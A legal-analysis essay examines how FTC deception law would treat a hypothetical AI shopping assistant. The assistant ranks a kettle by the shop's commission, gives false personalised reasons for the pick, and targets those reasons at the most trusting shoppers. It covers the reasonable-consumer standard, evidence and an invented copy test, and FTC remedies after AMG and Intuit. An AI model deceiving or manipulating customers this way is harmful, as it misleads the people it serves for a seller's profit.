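A shopper's ability to protect herself matters much less when the assistant gives a false reason, because the test for deception doesn't depend on whether she could have avoided the injury. Education can make her doubt the reason, but she would need the shop's records to tell whether her doubt is justified.

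Teaching people to doubt every explanation would also be unfair to honest shops. Suppose one shop ranks kettles by fit and another by commission, and both explain their top pick with "because it best fits what you asked for". If customers doubt both explanations equally, the honest shop gives up commissions and gains nothing from telling the truth. Enforcement against false reasons helps the honest shop by giving customers grounds to believe what they read.

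Education could nevertheless make the law easier to enforce. A shopper who has learned about commissions may ask the assistant, "Did anyone pay you to recommend this?" If it falsely said no, the FTC would have an express claim to pursue, where it might otherwise have had only the company's failure to mention the commission. The shopper still needs the law to give the company a reason to answer truthfully.

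## Who the reasonable consumer is when every explanation is personal

A deceptive advertising case usually starts with one advertisement that thousands of people saw. An AI assistant that sells kettles, however, writes a new reply for each customer. A shopper who mentions green tea reads about a temperature dial, while a parent of small children reads about a handle that stays cool, and neither sees what the assistant told the other. Courts ask how a reasonable consumer would understand a message, but they developed that test for messages that many consumers saw.

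### Targeted groups and misled minorities

The FTC's rule for messages aimed at a particular group can apply to any audience, because the groups named in its 1983 letter are only examples. In one case, the agency agreed that exaggerated toy advertisements exploit children, who are too inexperienced to expect exaggeration. In a weight-loss case, it considered how easily people who dread dieting are drawn to a promise that they can lose weight without it, and so would not let the seller play down the need to eat less. It also judged a land company's sales talks by the sophistication of the people who heard them. Sales talks vary from customer to customer, so personal messages are not entirely new to the law.

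The letter gives no percentage for the "significant minority" of consumers who must be misled for a claim to be deceptive. In *Firestone v. FTC* (1973), a survey found that about 15% of people took an advertisement for "The Safe Tire" to mean that every tyre was free from defects. The appeals court wrote that a finding of deception would be hard to overturn if an advertisement misled 15%, or even 10%, of buyers. The question does not arise in British law, because its "average consumer" is not a statistical average, as Linklaters' *Consumer deep dive* notes.

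The percentage of consumers misled also depends on who is counted. If only one person saw a reply, the percentage is either 0 or 100. It is more sensible to count everyone who received replies from the same system under the same instructions. The 1983 letter allows for this, because the FTC looks at a seller's whole course of dealing and not only at single advertisements.

But measuring deception across all customers can hide deception aimed at a few. Suppose the assistant handles 40,000 kettle conversations a year and gives a false reason only to the 1,600 shoppers who seem most trusting. If 70% of them believe it, the shop has misled 1,120 people, or 2.8% of all its kettle customers, which a court might dismiss as an insignificant few. Under the rule about targeted groups, the relevant figure is the 70%, because only those 1,600 people were given the false reason. If courts used the 2.8%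 instead, a seller could reduce its legal risk by giving false reasons only to the shoppers most likely to believe them.

### Reasons fitted to one person

Bloomberg Law's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard* (2026) reports that consumer law specialists see the standard weakening. Law professor Lauren Willis says that with today's targeting "you would be deceiving all these little groups in slightly different ways". Consultant Ceren Canal Aruoba asks whom courts should compare a consumer with, now that people no longer see the same advertisements. She expects courts to rely more on surveys.

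In the kettle shopper's case, a court would do better to judge the remark about guests noticing the steel finish from the viewpoint of an ordinary person who had told the assistant the same things she had. This standard naturally extends the rule about targeted groups. If the court used the ordinary visitor to the shop instead, it would treat the remark as if it were printed on a poster, even though the assistant chose it for someone who had just admitted that her old kettle embarrassed her. If the court asked only what this shopper believed, the shop would be liable for misunderstandings it couldn't foresee.

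This would also fit the FTC's reason for not holding bakers liable when a few people think Danish pastry comes from Denmark. An advertiser who addresses everyone can't guard against "every conceivable misconception". But if a customer tells a chatbot that she wants pastry from Denmark, and it recommends a local Danish pastry as what she asked for, the seller is exploiting a misconception that her request revealed. The 1983 letter cites a standard summary of American tort law for a similar principle on materiality, that a fact can be material if the speaker knows this listener is likely to consider it important.

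The same standard would sometimes help the shop. A shopper who mentions that she used to negotiate commissions for an online retailer is like a doctor reading a drug advertisement. Tailoring also isn't suspicious in itself, since a green tea drinker benefits from hearing about a temperature dial.

Shoppers may not expect tailoring at all. The *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) argues that in many markets personalised prices contradict consumers' reasonable expectations. *AI and Consumer Protection* observes that people are often unaware that a company has tailored its advertising to them. The argument that tailoring defies expectations is weaker for a chatbot's reasons than for prices, because people who describe their needs to an assistant expect its answer to reflect those needs. They may not, however, expect it to choose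 its reasons for their effect on them.

Dickinson (2026), in *Consumer Rights and Algorithms*, doubts that the problem is new. He argues that online scams have no special power to deceive and differ from older ones mainly in efficiency, since reaching one more victim costs almost nothing. He considers sellers' concern for their reputations and buyers' own caution the most important protections, backed by legal remedies for fraud. Salesmen have always adapted their pitch to the customer, but a kettle shopper who reads only her own conversation is unlikely to learn anything that would damage the shop's reputation.

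In Bloomberg Law's report, Rory Van Loo, another law professor, suggests that people may trust shopping agents more than sellers because they see the agents as helpers, and that the law may need to recognise this extra vulnerability. Mark Bartholomew, also a law professor, hopes that such agents will protect people from sales tricks. Willis doubts it: "If it's a tech war, the businesses are going to win." Canal Aruoba raises the possibility that the consumer will no longer decide what to buy. If a shopper's own agent read the shop's reasons and bought the kettle, an investigator would have to test whether the false reason changed what the agent bought, because a survey of human readers would not show this.

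### Why breaches are hard to detect

Jeannie Paterson, an Australian law professor, argues that broad bans on misleading conduct suit AI shopping tools well in principle. She says it is difficult to show that a company has broken them because of the tools' opacity, adaptivity, scale and personalisation.

All four affect the kettle case. The shopper can't see the ranking behind the reply. The system adapts, so the version that advised her in March may no longer exist when an investigator asks about it in June. The shop has too many conversations for anyone to read. Even if two customers compare notes, they will probably assume they heard different reasons because they asked for different things.

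Paterson considers whether the transparency that codes of AI ethics recommend could help if regulators made it effective. The assistant's own explanation can't supply that transparency, so the shop would have to open its records. In *The Hidden Harms of Targeted Advertising by Algorithms*, Paterson, Chang and colleagues also doubt that asking people to consent to data use protects them adequately. They recommend combining bans and warnings with existing rules against misleading and unfair conduct.

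Willis warns in *Deception by Design* that personalised selling could make deception practically immune from the law. A system designed only to maximise profit will learn to deceive whenever that is profitable, even if nobody at the company intends it, so investigators may find no incriminating memo. Judges, experts and survey respondents can't put themselves in the position of a customer whom the system reached at her most receptive moment. She also thinks each message has too many versions to test even a representative sample.

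She proposes looking at customers' beliefs instead of companies' messages. If customers bought something while holding a false belief about a material fact, courts would presume that the business that profited had caused the belief. The business could rebut this by showing that the belief came from somewhere else. Alternatively, courts could treat profiting from customers' confusion as unfair, whoever caused it. The second proposal conflicts with the FTC's reasoning in *International Harvester*, since buyers hold many mistaken beliefs that sellers did nothing to create. The presumption is easier to defend, because the kettle shop knows what its assistant told people and the customer usually can't prove it.

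### Evidence from words, witnesses and records

An investigator would begin by reading the replies. If most include "because it best fits what you asked for", personalisation hardly matters, because the shop has made the same claim thousands of times. "This one suits you best" makes much the same claim. The FTC can establish such express claims without a survey. It would have more trouble showing from the words alone what shoppers infer from warm praise of one kettle and a flat sentence about another.

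Customers can testify about what they understood. Under the 1983 letter, this testimony is particularly useful when the seller spoke to them in person. In one case against a car dealer, testimony showed that salesmen had talked some buyers into ignoring a warning in their contracts. A marketing researcher could also testify about how one-sided caveats affect readers, and a computer scientist about how the ranking program and the language model work together. But a few witnesses can't show how many shoppers misunderstood, and an expert's estimate is only as reliable as the research behind it.

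The most valuable evidence is in the shop's records. Conversation logs show what the assistant wrote, and the system instructions, including old versions, show what the shop told it to do. With the commission contracts and ranking scores, an investigator can rerun requests without the commission. Training records show what the shop rewarded, which partly answers Willis's point about intent. Even if nobody wanted the assistant to give false reasons, the FTC could presume that the false claims were material if managers kept rewarding it for revenue after seeing that its reasons were false.

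Chatbot logs can give investigators a record that they lack for conversations with human salespeople. In a 2022 case over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a California appeals court reduced Johnson & Johnson's penalties from about $344 million to $302 million. It removed the part based on sales representatives' conversations because the state had not shown what the representatives had said. A chatbot's operator can store every word, but it might also delete the logs after 30 days, leaving little evidence for an investigator who arrived later.

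### A copy test for the kettle

Suppose the shop has logs of 40,000 conversations about kettles from the past year, and rerunning the requests shows that the $90 kettle was listed first because of the commission in 12,400 of them. In those conversations, any shopper who believed the choice was based only on her needs was mistaken. A copy test can estimate how many shoppers formed that belief because of the replies.

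The researchers recruit 600 people who expect to buy a small kitchen appliance online. Half read an actual conversation. The other half, the control group, read a neutral version with the same request, kettles, prices and order. In this version, the assistant lists the same facts about each kettle and gives no reason for the order. Nobody knows who sponsored the survey. The researchers first ask an open question, "Why do you think the assistant put this kettle first?", because asking about commissions straight away would suggest the answer. They then offer four choices. The results are invented.

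| What decided the top choice? | Actual replies | Neutral replies |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the shopper asked for | 156 (52%) | 66 (22%) |
| Her needs and the shop's interests | 75 (25%) | 99 (33%) |
| Only the shop's interests | 24 (8%) | 60 (20%) |
| Don't know | 45 (15%) | 75 (25%) |

The 52% overstates the effect of the assistant's wording. Some people guess, some read carelessly, and others already assume that shopping assistants are impartial. The control group shows how many people choose the first answer for such reasons, so the researchers subtract it:

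52% − 22% = 30 percentage points

With 300 people in each group, the margin of error is about seven points, so the true effect is probably between 23 and 37 points. Even 23 points is well above the percentages in *Firestone*.

The shop and the FTC might disagree about how to treat the control group. The 22% who read neutral replies were also wrong about the ranking, but the assistant had said nothing to cause their mistake, so it looks more like the result of a pure omission. Under Willis's presumption, they could also count as misled unless the shop showed where else the belief came from. To measure the effect of the half-truth, the researchers could show a third group the actual replies with a clear sentence about the commission added. If only 12% of that group thought that needs alone had decided the choice, leaving out the sentence would have misled 40 people in every 100.

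### Sampling from thousands of conversations

The test would be unfair if the FTC picked the worst conversation or the shop picked the mildest. The two sides should agree on a sampling method before anyone chooses a transcript. The researchers could sort the 12,400 conversations by what the assistant wrote, then draw 60 at random, with each kind represented in proportion to how often it occurs. They would remove names and other private details, write a neutral version of each conversation, and show the original and neutral versions to five people each, which uses all 600 respondents.

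| What the assistant wrote | Share of conversations | Transcripts | Actual: "only her needs" | Neutral: "only her needs" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said the kettle came first because it fitted best | 50% | 30 | 70% | 22% | 48 points |
| Connected features with personal details | 30% | 18 | 40% | 22% | 18 points |
| Only listed attractive features | 20% | 12 | 25% | 22% | 3 points |

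The weighted average of the differences is 30 points, as before, but the breakdown is more useful to a court. The evidence against the stated reason is strong, but the evidence about personal details is weaker because, with 90 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from about 5 to 31 points. The three-point difference for replies that only listed features could easily be chance, so this test would give the FTC no basis for challenging those replies.

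Using many transcripts matters more than it may seem. People who read the same transcript tend to answer alike, so five of them provide less information than five people who read different ones. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people who read each transcript and ρ measures how alike their answers are, from 0 for no more alike than anyone else's to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.05, five readers per transcript give a multiplier of 1.2, and the margin of error rises from about seven points to eight. If the researchers had used only two transcripts with 150 readers each, the multiplier would be 8.45 and the margin about 21 points. A modest sample can therefore represent thousands of differing replies, and Willis's objection about their number is less serious than she suggests.

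Her objection about context is harder to answer. The respondents read advice that the assistant wrote for somebody else, and most of them have never felt embarrassed about a kettle. They may also suspect a motive more readily than real customers do, so the test may understate how many shoppers the assistant misled.

The researchers could instead randomly assign each respondent to talk to a saved copy of the assistant in either its steered version or a neutral one. Salvi and colleagues used a similar design in their book experiment. Each respondent would then receive reasons fitted to her own wishes, and the test would compare two systems instead of two texts. It still couldn't recreate the circumstances in which a shopper used the assistant, such as being tired and wanting to stop looking at kettles.

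### Who can bring a case

The FTC doesn't need a customer complaint to investigate. State attorneys general can also investigate under their own laws, and many can seek penalties as well as refunds. California allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so personalisation could make deception more expensive if a court counted each misleading conversation as a separate violation.

Competitors can sue for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. The maker of the $55 kettle would be a plausible plaintiff, because the assistant's flat description may have cost it sales. It would generally need a survey if the false claim was implied, but not if it was literal. Courts also require "commercial advertising or promotion", which usually excludes isolated remarks to individual customers. The shop could argue that each reply was a private conversation, and the kettle's maker would answer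 that thousands of replies from one system amount to a campaign.

Consumers can't sue under the Lanham Act, and under state law a $35 claim is worth bringing only as a class action, in which one case covers many customers. The shop would object that every customer read something different, so the class should rely on what its members share, such as the commission and the system's instructions. The shop's terms may also require individual arbitration, which can block a class action altogether. Offering to take the kettle back would not be a complete defence, at least before the FTC, which has held that a money-back guarantee doesn't excuse deceptive advertising because returning a product takes time and money.

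### What the FTC can order and recover

FTC orders typically prohibit a company from conveying a false message "expressly or by implication", which suits a system that words the same claim differently each time. An order against the kettle shop could prohibit the assistant from misrepresenting why it recommends a product and require a clear notice when a commission changes the ranking. It could also require the shop to keep its logs and past instructions so that the FTC can check compliance.

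Recovering customers' money is much harder. The FTC used to routinely sue in federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act and ask judges to order refunds. On 22 April 2021, the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that Section 13(b) allows courts to stop a practice but not to award money. Such suits had been the agency's main way of obtaining money for first-time violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021).

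The agency could still use Section 19 of the Act, but it usually had to win an order in its own tribunal first. It then had to prove in federal court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Proving this might be easy if managers told the kettle assistant to hide commissions, but difficult if the model had learned to leave them out without anyone noticing.

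The FTC had ordered Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, to stop advertising products as free unless it met detailed conditions. In March 2026 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, cancelled the order. *Intuit, Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026) held that legal claims of deceptive advertising resemble traditional suits for fraud and must therefore be heard by a court rather than the agency. The judges also criticised the order as too broad, since it covered all of Intuit's products for twenty years.

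The Fifth Circuit covers only Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business or used the practice at issue. Intuit, a California company, came before the Fifth Circuit this way, and a national online shop could do the same. The Department of Justice (2026) told Congress in June that it would not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. It pointed out that the ruling covers only deceptive advertising and that the FTC can still bring those claims in federal court. However, *AMG* prevents the FTC from recovering money there under Section 13(b).

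Cooley's *Fifth Circuit Holds FTC Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claims Is Unconstitutional* (2026) describes how the FTC can still obtain money. The agency can seek penalties or refunds when a company breaks a specific statute or rule. It can also seek penalties from a company that knew the agency had condemned the same conduct in an earlier case, so it sends companies notices describing such cases. Cooley expects more of these notices, more unfairness claims and closer cooperation with the states. Intuit had already agreed in 2022 to pay the states $141 million over its "free" advertising.

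Several proposals in Congress would restore the FTC's powers. The agency returned $11.2 billion in the five years before *AMG* and $2 billion in the five years after, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell-Led Bill Would Restore FTC Authority to Return Billions to Consumers*. The bill would again let courts order refunds under Section 13(b), and the FTC's chairman agreed that Congress should act quickly. A House bill with the same purpose followed on 30 July, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Menendez, Clarke Reintroduce Legislation to Restore FTC Authority to Return Money* (2026).

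Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Castor Introduce Legislation to Modernize FTC and Strengthen Consumer Protections* (2026) announced two more bills on 1 October. They would allow penalties for a first violation and let the FTC's own lawyers seek them without going through the Justice Department. None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. If the FTC sued the kettle shop today for a first violation of Section 5, it could probably make the shop stop, but the shop might keep the commissions it had already earned.
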